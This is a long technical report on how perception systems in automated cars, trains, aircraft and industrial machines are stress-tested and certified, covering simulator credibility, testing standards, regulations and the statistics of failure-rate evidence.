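A combined coverage figure may not show how much of the evidence depends on the simulator. Suppose a manufacturer divides visibility, rain and light into five levels each, which gives 125 combinations. It tests all 125 in simulation, 8 on a track and 30 on public roads, with 5 tested on both track and road. Combined coverage is 100 percent, but only 33 combinations have been physically tested. The evidence for the other 92 depends entirely on how accurate the simulation is.

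The clauses Foretellix quotes don't fully support its claims that reasonable coverage is a pass-or-fail criterion and that miles driven do not count as evidence. The clauses set no minimum figure for coverage. One manufacturer could also divide the same range of fog into five levels and another into 50, and both could report full coverage. An assessor therefore has to examine how the manufacturer chose the levels as well as the final percentage.

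The tests also have to include conditions at and beyond the limits of the operational design domain. For perception software, this means testing whether the system detects when fog has become too thick for it to handle. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's system for failing to do this.

The credibility requirement also applies to physical tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists track testing and real-world testing alongside simulation under this requirement. A track test can give misleading results if, for example, a dummy reflects radar differently from a person.

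Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft GTR, says that authorities would judge whether each test environment was suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance on Regulation 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them run these tests virtually, inside or outside the operational design domain, if the simulator can handle the conditions. For instance, an assessor could ask for 20 new fog scenarios to check whether the manufacturer had reported only its best results. But if the manufacturer's simulator makes fog too easy to see through, the new runs will contain the same error.

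### A credibility assessment, step by step

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises, gives a detailed method for assessing a virtual test environment. The method, set out in an annex, covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. Most of the annex consists of recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a similar method for fully automated vehicles, with more of it worded as requirements.

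Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a simulator to show that its car detects a stopped vehicle at least 50 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. The assessment would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer defines the claim. It describes the simulator, its assumptions and the conditions it can represent, such as even fog in daylight. It also justifies how far simulated results may differ from real ones.
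2. It decides how thorough the assessment has to be. This depends on how much harm a wrong result could cause and how much the simulation influences the final product. A camera model that supplies the main evidence about fog needs a full assessment, while a program that only draws graphs of the results may need none. In less clear cases, the assessor decides.
3. It keeps records of versions, data and training. Every result submitted for certification should be traceable to the version of the simulator that produced it. The manufacturer also records where its validation data came from and why it trusts the people who validate and use the simulator.
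4. It verifies that the program does the intended calculation. With the fog equation used earlier, an object 50 metres away should keep about 22 percent of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres. If the program gives 30 percent, it contains a mistake. The right answer shows only that the programmers implemented the equation correctly, not that real fog follows it.
5. It changes the inputs slightly to find out which ones matter most. In this equation, a 10 percent error in visibility changes the detection distance by 10 percent, while an error in tyre friction does not change it at all. The manufacturer should therefore measure visibility with particular care.
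6. It validates the simulation against real measurements. It might compare how often the software detects the vehicle, how the car's speed changes, or when it starts to brake.
7. It estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin.
8. It puts all this into a "simulation handbook" for the authority. The assessor audits the handbook, may test the simulator, and can ask the manufacturer to repeat virtual or physical tests if their results do not match well enough.

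The safety margin can change the verdict. Suppose the detector finds the stopped vehicle once the fog leaves 20 percent of its contrast. Rearranging the fog equation gives:

detection distance = visibility × ln(1 ÷ contrast needed) ÷ 3

At a visibility of 100 metres, this distance is 100 × 1.61 ÷ 3, or about 54 metres, so the car passes. But the real visibility in the validation tests may have been 10 percent lower than measured, and the detector may sometimes need 22 percent of the contrast. If both are true, the distance is 90 × 1.51 ÷ 3, or about 45 metres, and the car fails. The manufacturer could improve the detector, reduce the uncertainty with better measurements, or limit its claim to visibilities above about 110 metres.

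UNECE also asks manufacturers to distinguish random variation, such as the positions of raindrops, from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, such as an unmeasured film of dirt on the lens. Manufacturers can measure random variation but not reduce it.

The manufacturer chooses the metrics, the validation scenarios and the required level of agreement. The annex accepts validation at one or more of three levels: individual parts, such as the weather, camera and vehicle models; combinations of parts; and the whole simulation. A manufacturer could therefore compare braking distances without ever comparing real and simulated camera images. The annex recommends that the validation scenarios cover the system's limits as far as possible, so an assessor would have good reason to object if a claim about fog relied on comparisons made in clear weather. The paired tests with a small indoor car described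 earlier show why the comparisons should match the claim, because the same simulator was adequate for testing a planner but misleading for testing perception.

Under the EU version, the assessment should produce an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the virtual tool. A simulator could therefore be credible for light fog by day but have no accepted use at night.

Under Regulation 171, virtual tests mostly supplement physical ones. The approval authority tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer supplies further evidence, which can include virtual tests, about relevant situations that did not occur on the drive. The regulation also defines detection range as the distance at which the system reliably recognises an object, allowing for sensor wear over the vehicle's lifetime. Simulating only a new, clean camera would therefore not establish this range.

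WP.29 members are also considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a workshop in May wanted to start from the text on automated driving. They still had to agree on the skills auditors need, among other things.

### What ISO/PAS 34506 leaves to others

On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. It covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

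Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification: how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can include the qualification in their evidence for Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

The ISO specification excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as models of a camera or a vehicle's movement, and the performance of the driving system itself. A manufacturer with a qualified environment still has to show that its camera model reproduces glare, noise and fog accurately enough, and that the car drives safely.

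Checking only the whole environment can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a real car detects a stopped vehicle at 50 metres and brakes at 5 m/s². In the simulator, the camera model is too noisy, so the car detects the vehicle at only 35 metres, but the brake model is too strong and slows it at 8 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the results are:

| Speed | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | Stops 10 m short | Stops 10 m short |
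| 83 km/h | Hits the vehicle | Stops 1.8 m short |

A comparison at 72 km/h would show perfect agreement, but at 83 km/h the simulator would pass a car that crashes. Checking the detection distance and the braking separately would reveal both errors.

The specification may also need updating for newer simulators. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

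### Standards for choosing scenarios

Three other ISO standards help manufacturers decide what to test. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which includes the effects of poor weather on a working sensor.

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) applies this idea to automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Testers identify factors that increase risk, derive critical scenarios from them, and assign each scenario to simulation, a test track or the road. The standard's annexes on scenarios that are difficult for perception and on qualifying virtual test platforms are informative, meaning they contain no binding requirements.

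The scenarios in ISO 34502 account for general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not for the weaknesses of a particular product. This lets regulators use the same scenarios for different cars. But testers need other methods to find failures such as a neural network misclassifying an object it has detected, so a manufacturer still needs an adversarial search on its own software.

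ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) covers the next step, which is to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. To become a test case, a scenario such as "a stopped car in fog at dusk" also needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. Here the inputs might include a visibility of 100 metres, and the expected result might be detection at 50 metres or more.

### EU approval of automated vehicles

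The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Simulation can contribute to an approval, but the European Commission does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that do not apply to the vehicle's operational design domain.

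In these tests, pedestrians cross at 5 km/h and cyclists at 15 km/h, and a car ahead swerves, revealing a stationary obstacle. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch.

The manufacturer must also show that the perception system has "adequate robustness" against sensor faults and bad weather. The regulation gives heavy rain and low sun as examples of critical conditions, but the minimum tests set no rain rate, visibility or light level. Virtual tests could supply much of the evidence of robustness. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the rules more broadly for leaving risks unresolved at approval and continuing to experiment on the public.

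In March 2026 the EU added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. Under the earlier scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated parking but adds technical requirements and tests, several of which deliberately make perception difficult:

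- Testers cover the sensors that monitor the car's path while it is driving.
- They place objects that are hard to detect in its path, for example ones with a uniform surface or little contrast with the background.
- They disconnect a sensor that the car needs.
- They put the "smallest relevant object" behind curves and near the top or bottom of ramps.

The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. This gives it more control than if the manufacturer proposed them, but authorities in different countries could set different criteria.

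The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. This definition is weak because a system that cannot detect a small child could face an easier test than one that can. The car still has to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so the authority should check that the object is small enough for the car park in question.

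### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for car buyers. A manufacturer can still sell a car with a poor rating, but the rating may put buyers off. In Euro NCAP's standard crash avoidance tests, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at different speeds and points of impact, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection of these predictions on a track.

For 2026, Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", which vary the standard tests to make them more like real driving. Some vary the movement of the other vehicle or let a person drive instead of a robot. Others make perception harder with darkness, glare, rain, fog, dirt, ice or an unusual-looking vehicle. The darkness layer is set at 1 lux, which is more specific than the EU's requirement for robustness in adverse conditions.

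In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect sensors. Most of the researchers work for the Spanish test company IDIADA, and one works for Euro NCAP. They fitted a saloon with a production-grade camera and long-range radar, and used driving robots to repeat the same approaches to a target car. For ground truth, they used satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres.

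The target counted as detected if its reported position was off by no more than 5 metres or 15 percent of the true distance, whichever was larger. At 100 metres, a position could be up to 15 metres out and still count. The size of the errors was measured separately.

| Change from the standard test | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Much lower detection rate, larger errors in distance and speed | No significant change |
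| Target's heading | Fewer detections beyond 100 m, larger distance errors closer in | Change in sideways position error |
| Objects beside the road | No significant change | Small change in distance error |
| Target's speed | No significant change | Small change in distance error in two scenarios |

The result for darkness is unsurprising, and it gives testers a simple way to check a simulator. If a simulated night barely affects the camera, or affects the radar as badly as the camera, they should suspect the sensor models.

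The experiment used only one camera and one radar, and all the targets were cars, so it does not show how well the camera would detect pedestrians in the dark. In most of the tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected it early enough to provide useful results, because the camera's view was too narrow and the test car had no radar at its corners. Perez and colleagues also tested the sensors without a complete braking system, so they could not show how often a car would have crashed.

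They conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That is plausible for small changes in the target's movement but less convincing for darkness, because braking software cannot react to a car that no sensor has detected. A system that combines the camera with radar may detect the car anyway, but they did not test one.

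They also did not test the weather layers, because Euro NCAP leaves many of the perception layers to field data from public roads. This data contains real fog and dirt, which avoids simulation errors. But nobody can set the density of the fog or repeat the same approach in clear air, so it is harder to measure how much the fog reduced detection.

Another reason changes in a target's appearance are difficult to test on a track is that manufacturers train cameras and radars to recognise real vehicles and people, while the track uses standard dummies designed to resemble them. If testers change a dummy's shape or colour and the car fails to brake, they cannot tell whether the car would also have missed a real vehicle that looked like that.

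## How do rail, aviation and industrial machines differ?

Most of the tests so far checked whether a car detects something tens of metres ahead. A train has to detect obstacles much farther away because it takes so long to stop. An aircraft landing by camera has to estimate its own position and how wrong that estimate could be. An industrial machine has to detect a person a metre or two away. These differences change which stresses matter and what counts as a pass.

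### Long braking distances on the railway

Suppose a car and a train are both travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). The car brakes at 5 m/s² and the train at 0.7 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, each needs a distance of *v*² ÷ (2 × braking) to stop:

- The car needs about 49 metres.
- The train needs about 353 metres.

With the same camera, a person 353 metres away covers about a fiftieth as many pixels as one 49 metres away. In thin fog with a visibility of 500 metres, the nearer person keeps 74 percent of her contrast and the farther one 12 percent, according to the fog equation used earlier. At 353 metres, a camera misaligned by 0.4 degrees misplaces an object by 2.5 metres, enough to make someone standing beside the track appear to be on it. The lowest step of a severity ladder designed for cars would therefore be too severe for a train.

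Driverless metros are common because their tracks are closed off. On an open branch line, software would have to take over the driver's job of watching for people, animals and cars on level crossings. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has proposed a way to test such software virtually, which Wild, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*:

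1. An ordinary train, with a driver on board, travels the line and records it with cameras, lidar and radar.
2. A program extracts the track, trees, buildings and other fixed objects from the recordings and builds a labelled 3D model.
3. Engineers or software divide the line into situations, such as open track, stations and level crossings.
4. Testers add moving objects to each situation, guided by an analysis of what could go wrong. For example, a car might block a crossing.
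5. They combine the results into a verdict for the whole line and a list of its weak spots.

This suits railways better than roads because a train's route is usually fixed and engineers can record it in advance. Wild and colleagues cite evidence from road data that mismatched layouts, such as different lane widths, harm detection more than unrealistic visuals do. But the real data mostly supplies the background. Dangerous situations rarely occur during a recording, so the car on the crossing, which the software most needs to detect, would usually be artificial.

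The framework is still a proposal. Wild and colleagues list nine requirements for it and know of no complete tool that meets them all. They want to connect existing simulators through a road-vehicle standard called the Open Simulation Interface, but the standard has no categories for rails or switches, and its traffic lights cannot represent railway signals. They still have to record a test track and specify a system to test.

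### What rail researchers have demonstrated

DLR has run a much smaller closed-loop test, described in *A Scenario-Based Simulation Framework for Testing of Highly Automated Railway Systems* (Wild, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted OpenRails, an open-source train game, to simulate a level crossing without barriers. The train had to stop and sound its horn, wait until the crossing was clear, enter slowly and then leave quickly.

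If the train arrives late in such a test, the car may already have driven away, and the train won't face the hazard. DLR's program therefore times the car's movements to the train's progress, so that the car blocks the crossing when the train is 30 to 70 metres away. The program then stops adjusting the car's timing, because the car might otherwise move out of the train's way.

The train and car stayed within about 12 centimetres of the planned scenario, and the train stopped and restarted correctly. The researchers checked this by watching the simulated camera view. The system under test was a simple controller that already knew where the crossing was and looked for obstacles in simulated lidar data. The experiment supports DLR's method of controlling a test but provides little evidence about perception in fog or darkness. The simulator would also need to qualify under EN 50128, the European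 standard for railway software, before anyone could use it for certification.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) describes a test at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology of an automated shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of a Munich rail yard. Schäfer and Cichon used plain cubes as obstacles because they consider machine-learning classifiers not yet ready for approval. The software, KaITrain, grouped neighboring lidar points into objects and stopped the locomotive if one was in its path, without needing to identify the object.

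Schäfer and Cichon increased the cubes from 0 to 3 metres in steps of half a metre and made 56 runs in sunny weather. They found several faults:

- KaITrain reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but not larger ones, because the default settings of its grouping program did not suit them.
- It stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track because its map was too crude.
- With no obstacle ahead, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

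A tester who assumed that the smallest obstacle was the hardest to detect would have missed the first fault. The map had only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track. If evenly spaced, they would be about 58 metres apart, and on a curve with a 200-metre radius, a straight line between two of them would be up to 2 metres off the real track.

None of this tests detection at a long braking distance. Schäfer and Cichon give a distance for only one scenario, in which the obstacle was 10 metres away. Tests at several hundred metres will need accurate long-range sensor models, which researchers are starting to build. *Virtual radar for the railway of tomorrow*, by Haider, Jacobs and colleagues, describes a simulated radar for automated trains and its initial validation.

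### Why vision software strains aviation certification

Engineers certify conventional aviation software by tracing requirements. They start with what the aircraft has to do, divide this into requirements for each system and program, and link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and a test that checks it. If a program has to warn the pilots when the aircraft is below a certain height, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the height with the limit.

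The behaviour of a neural network that finds runways comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that fulfil the requirement "detect the runway in low sun". EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level of the design to the next.

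Conventional measures of test coverage are also less useful for neural networks. For critical software, engineers have to show that their tests exercised the code. But a typical network does almost the same calculations for every image, so one clear photograph of a runway can exercise nearly all of its code without testing how the network performs in fog. The tests have to cover the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

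Under EASA's approach, an applicant would also have to show how it selected and labelled its data, whether the data represents the intended conditions, and how robust the trained model is. The agency wants validation to cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, so adversarial tests would clearly be relevant.

European aviation rules for AI are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it published a draft of the third issue of its AI guidance, which covers advanced automation where a person may be remote or absent. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

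The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing a joint aviation standard on machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives mid-2027 as the expected date for a document on use cases. For now, manufacturers have to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence they will need to provide.

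### Finding the runway

Landing by camera typically takes three steps. A detector finds the runway in the image, a second program locates points such as the runway's corners, and a third uses those points to calculate the aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step. Its operational design domain covers aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the landing threshold, no more than 3 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees.

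One aviation dataset contains about 110,000 images of 260 major airports, produced with five tools, including Google Earth and the flight simulator X-Plane. About half the airports were kept for testing, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising a runway.

One detector had an average precision of 0.97 when its box had to overlap the true one by at least 50 percent, but only 0.81 when the required overlap was 75 percent. This difference matters because the second program searches for runway corners inside the detector's box, and a box that cuts off part of the runway may leave out a corner.

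A detector trained only on runways within the domain found 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside it. A version trained on both groups found 7,808, but its average score within the domain fell from 0.70 to 0.63 because the evaluation counted the extra runways as false detections. Whether these detections are errors depends on the task. Detecting a neighbouring runway may help an aircraft locate itself, but landing on it could be disastrous.

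A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four tools. Training on images from all five tools gave the best average result. However, every test image was synthetic and showed clear weather, so these scores do not predict performance with a real camera at night or in fog.

### Limiting the position error

A pilot using satellite navigation needs to know how large the position error could be. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small, chosen probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre, the receiver indicates that the system is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

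*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to cameras. A neural network estimates where each runway corner is in the image and how uncertain that estimate is. Another program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. Four corners supply eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, leaving two spare measurements to check whether the corners are consistent. If the corners are too inconsistent, the system rejects them.

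A small fault can still pass this check. The program therefore calculates, for each direction:

protection level = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*

- *λ* is the size of disagreement that the check would miss only with an acceptably small probability.
- *g* is the position error that the worst possible faulty corner causes for each unit of disagreement.
- *σ* is the typical position error caused by ordinary noise.
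- *k* is the number of multiples of *σ* needed to meet the risk limit.

The researchers simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a typical error of one pixel in each coordinate and a risk limit of 1 in 100,000. At a distance of 2 kilometres, they obtained these protection levels:

| Direction | Camera estimates position and orientation | Other instruments supply orientation |
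|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically |

Locating more points on the runway also helps. At 1 kilometre, using 30 points instead of four reduced the protection level along the approach from over 400 metres to under 26.

Under this method, a stress test has to measure detection and also check, in each condition, whether the network's estimated uncertainty grows with its real error. Protection levels rise in proportion to the estimated pixel error. If fog doubles the real error and the estimate doubles too, the protection level doubles and the system may switch itself off, which reduces availability but is safe. If the estimate stays at one pixel, the protection level stays the same and is now wrong.

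The calculation also assumes that corners fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so two or more of the four would fail together only about 6 times in 100 million. But low sun could easily affect several corners at once. If one in ten faults involved two corners, the probability of a double fault would be about 4 in 100,000, which is four times the whole risk limit. Four corners are also too few to check for double faults.

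Confusing two parallel runways would be worse still, because all four corners could fit the wrong runway perfectly, leaving no disagreement to detect. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic, so tests need to cover this mistake.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real runway images. They say anyone using it in operation would first have to establish the detector's fault rate and check its reported uncertainty.

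### Protective sensors on industrial machines

Many factory machines stop when somebody interrupts a light curtain (a row of infrared beams) or enters an area covered by a laser scanner. Designers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the sensor and machine together take 0.5 seconds to react and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres, so the sensor has to detect them at least that far from the danger, plus an allowance for their reach.

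IEC 61496, the main series of standards for these sensors, includes tests for the effects of temperature, humidity, vibration and electrical interference. For optical sensors, it adds tests with light from sources such as lamps and flashing beacons. The sensor has to keep working normally under ordinary interference, while under stronger interference it may stop the machine unnecessarily but must not miss a person (a "failure to danger"). This is a clearer safety criterion than average precision because it treats missed people and false alarms separately.

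IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors more generally, including new types and combinations of sensors that have no product standard. It is useful for mobile robots and outdoor machines, where sunlight, rain and fog can affect detection.

A learned model makes the results of these tests harder to generalise. Any large enough opaque object interrupts a light curtain, so testers can check the curtain with a simple rod. A camera system that recognises people may detect someone standing in orange overalls but miss someone in grey crouching behind a pallet, so its tests have to vary clothing, posture and obstruction as well as light and temperature.

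The same fault can also affect different sensors differently. Heavy dirt on a light curtain blocks the beams, which stops the machine. Dirt on a camera may hide a person, and the machine will continue unless another program detects the poor view. Delays also matter, because a walking person gets 32 centimetres closer in the 0.2 seconds that a tracker may take to confirm a detection.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system misses a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Without a record of the event, nobody can tell whether the sensor or the training data was at fault. A virtual test could recreate the scene only if the forklift had stored enough data.

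### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, and the testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that this date has not changed. The EU changed the rules for AI in machines in July 2026, when it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Safety requirements for AI in machinery will now come mainly through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

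The European Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers without specific AI safeguards until then, and that voluntary standards cannot replace legal protection. The regulation's general safety requirements will still apply from January 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act during the transition. Until suitable standards exist, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical knowledge.

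As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

Most perception models stop learning before the manufacturer sells them, and it is debatable whether they count as "self-evolving". If they do not, a learned person detector may fall under the rules for ordinary devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess those devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law, for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they also need a notified body.

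### Inspection laboratories outside type approval

A company can also have its product inspected voluntarily. In 2025 NVIDIA announced an inspection laboratory as part of Halos, its set of safety products, which also includes computers for training AI, simulation software and computers for vehicles. The laboratory checks whether other companies' products work safely with NVIDIA's technology. It inspects them for functional safety, cybersecurity, AI safety and compliance with regulations.

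The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US organisation, accredited the laboratory's inspection programme, which means it judged the laboratory competent to carry out its inspections. The board does not inspect the products or decide whether they are safe enough to sell.

| | Approval authority | Notified body | NVIDIA's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it its role | The state | An EU member state | NVIDIA, with accreditation from the board |
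| What it examines | A vehicle type and the manufacturer's evidence | A product or quality system, against EU law | How safely a product works with NVIDIA's technology |
| What a pass means | The manufacturer may sell the type | The manufacturer may complete the legal conformity procedure | Supporting evidence, but no legal permission |

A manufacturer could include a Halos inspection in its safety case, but the assessor should check exactly what the laboratory inspected. An inspection of how a camera connects to NVIDIA's computer would not show that the perception model detects pedestrians in fog. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in products that use its technology. If a manufacturer trains its model, simulates its tests and has its product inspected with NVIDIA's help, the inspectors could miss a mistaken assumption built into the tools because they make it too, so some of the evidence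 should come from outside NVIDIA.

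## How much virtual testing is enough, and what must still be tested physically?

Virtual tests can show that perception software probably fails less often than a given limit, but only if the tests resemble real use and the simulator is accurate. A stricter limit requires more tests, and no number of tests can prove that the software never fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a manufacturer has to show that its detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. If the true miss rate is *p*, the detector finds any one pedestrian with a probability of 1 − *p*. It finds *n* pedestrians in a row with a probability of (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, provided that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds in another. For 95 percent confidence, the tester chooses *n* so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without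 a miss:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.0001, *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

A small number of trials reveals very little about how often a system fails. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 13.9 percent, and 50 such trials show only that it is below 5.8 percent.

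Good software can also fail such a test. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. Even one that misses 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. A plan that allows one miss fails good software less often but needs about 47,000 trials.

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance, because the formula no longer holds if they stop whenever the results look good. They also can't repeat the whole test until the detector passes. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

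By the same arithmetic, manufacturers cannot prove safety just by driving. In *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues cite about five road deaths per billion kilometres in OECD countries. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car does better, a manufacturer would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death.

### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 trials

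A camera that takes ten frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. Suppose the video shows 600 pedestrians for five seconds each. If a dark coat hides one of them in the first frame, it will probably hide her in the next one too, so her 50 frames are not 50 independent trials. A common approximation is:

independent trials = frames ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

*m* is the number of frames per pedestrian, and *r* is the correlation between the results in those frames, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,180 independent trials. With no misses, those trials support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 390. This limit is still optimistic, because all 600 pedestrians were on the same street in the same light.

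Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show with real data how much it matters whether each frame or each recording counts as a trial. They tested whether a lidar detector that met a limit on false detections in one condition, such as clear weather, still met it in another, such as rain. Across 240 comparisons, they reached a verdict in 168 when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted recordings. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings. To show a false-detection share below 1 percent, they would have needed at least 299 recordings to choose the detector's settings and another 368 to test them.

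A simulator can generate 30,000 different scenes, but these may not be independent either. If they all use the same 20 digital pedestrians, a detector that recognises all 20 will pass every scene. The results would be little evidence of how well it detects people who look different. Testers therefore need varied people, clothing and places as well as many runs.

When failures share a cause, the test hours in which that cause was present need to be counted separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of 2,000 hours of driving in which a lane-detection system did not fail. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in about 670 hours. But if low sun causes failures and only 20 of those hours had low sun, the limit for low sun is one failure in about seven hours.

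### From stressed tests to a failure rate on the road

Suppose a manufacturer runs half its tests in fog, although fog makes up only 1 percent of the car's use:

| Condition | Share of tests | Share of use | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50% | 1% | 40 in 1,000 | 4% |
| Clear | 50% | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

raw rate = 41 ÷ 2,000 = 2.05%

weighted rate = (0.01 × 4%) + (0.99 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.14%

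The raw rate is about 15 times too high, and the tester could change it by running more or fewer fog tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simpler example, a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 percent. With the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

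The same problem affects the pairwise test plans described earlier, because they give rare and common conditions similar numbers of tests. Testers can correct this by weighting the results, as long as they have tested every condition that matters. But weighting cannot correct a biased choice of tests within a condition, as when a search algorithm picks out hard fog scenes.

Errors in the weights and the simulator change the result by different amounts:

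| Assumption changed | Weighted rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| Fog makes up 2% of use, not 1% | 0.18% |
| The real failure rate in fog is twice the simulated one | 0.18% |
| The real failure rate in clear weather is twice the simulated one | 0.24% |
| The clear-weather rate is at its 95% upper limit, 0.47% | 0.51% |

The biggest uncertainty here comes from clear weather, where the estimate depends on a single failure. Another 10,000 clear-weather tests would make the overall estimate much more precise, while another 1,000 fog tests would hardly help. But more tests would not correct errors in the simulator or in the assumed share of fog.

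An overall failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin but 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the detector misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock therefore wants testers to apply the limit to each group separately. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that keeps a separate failure estimate for each driving situation and updates it with evidence from use. On a public driving dataset, the method revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that an overall rate had hidden.

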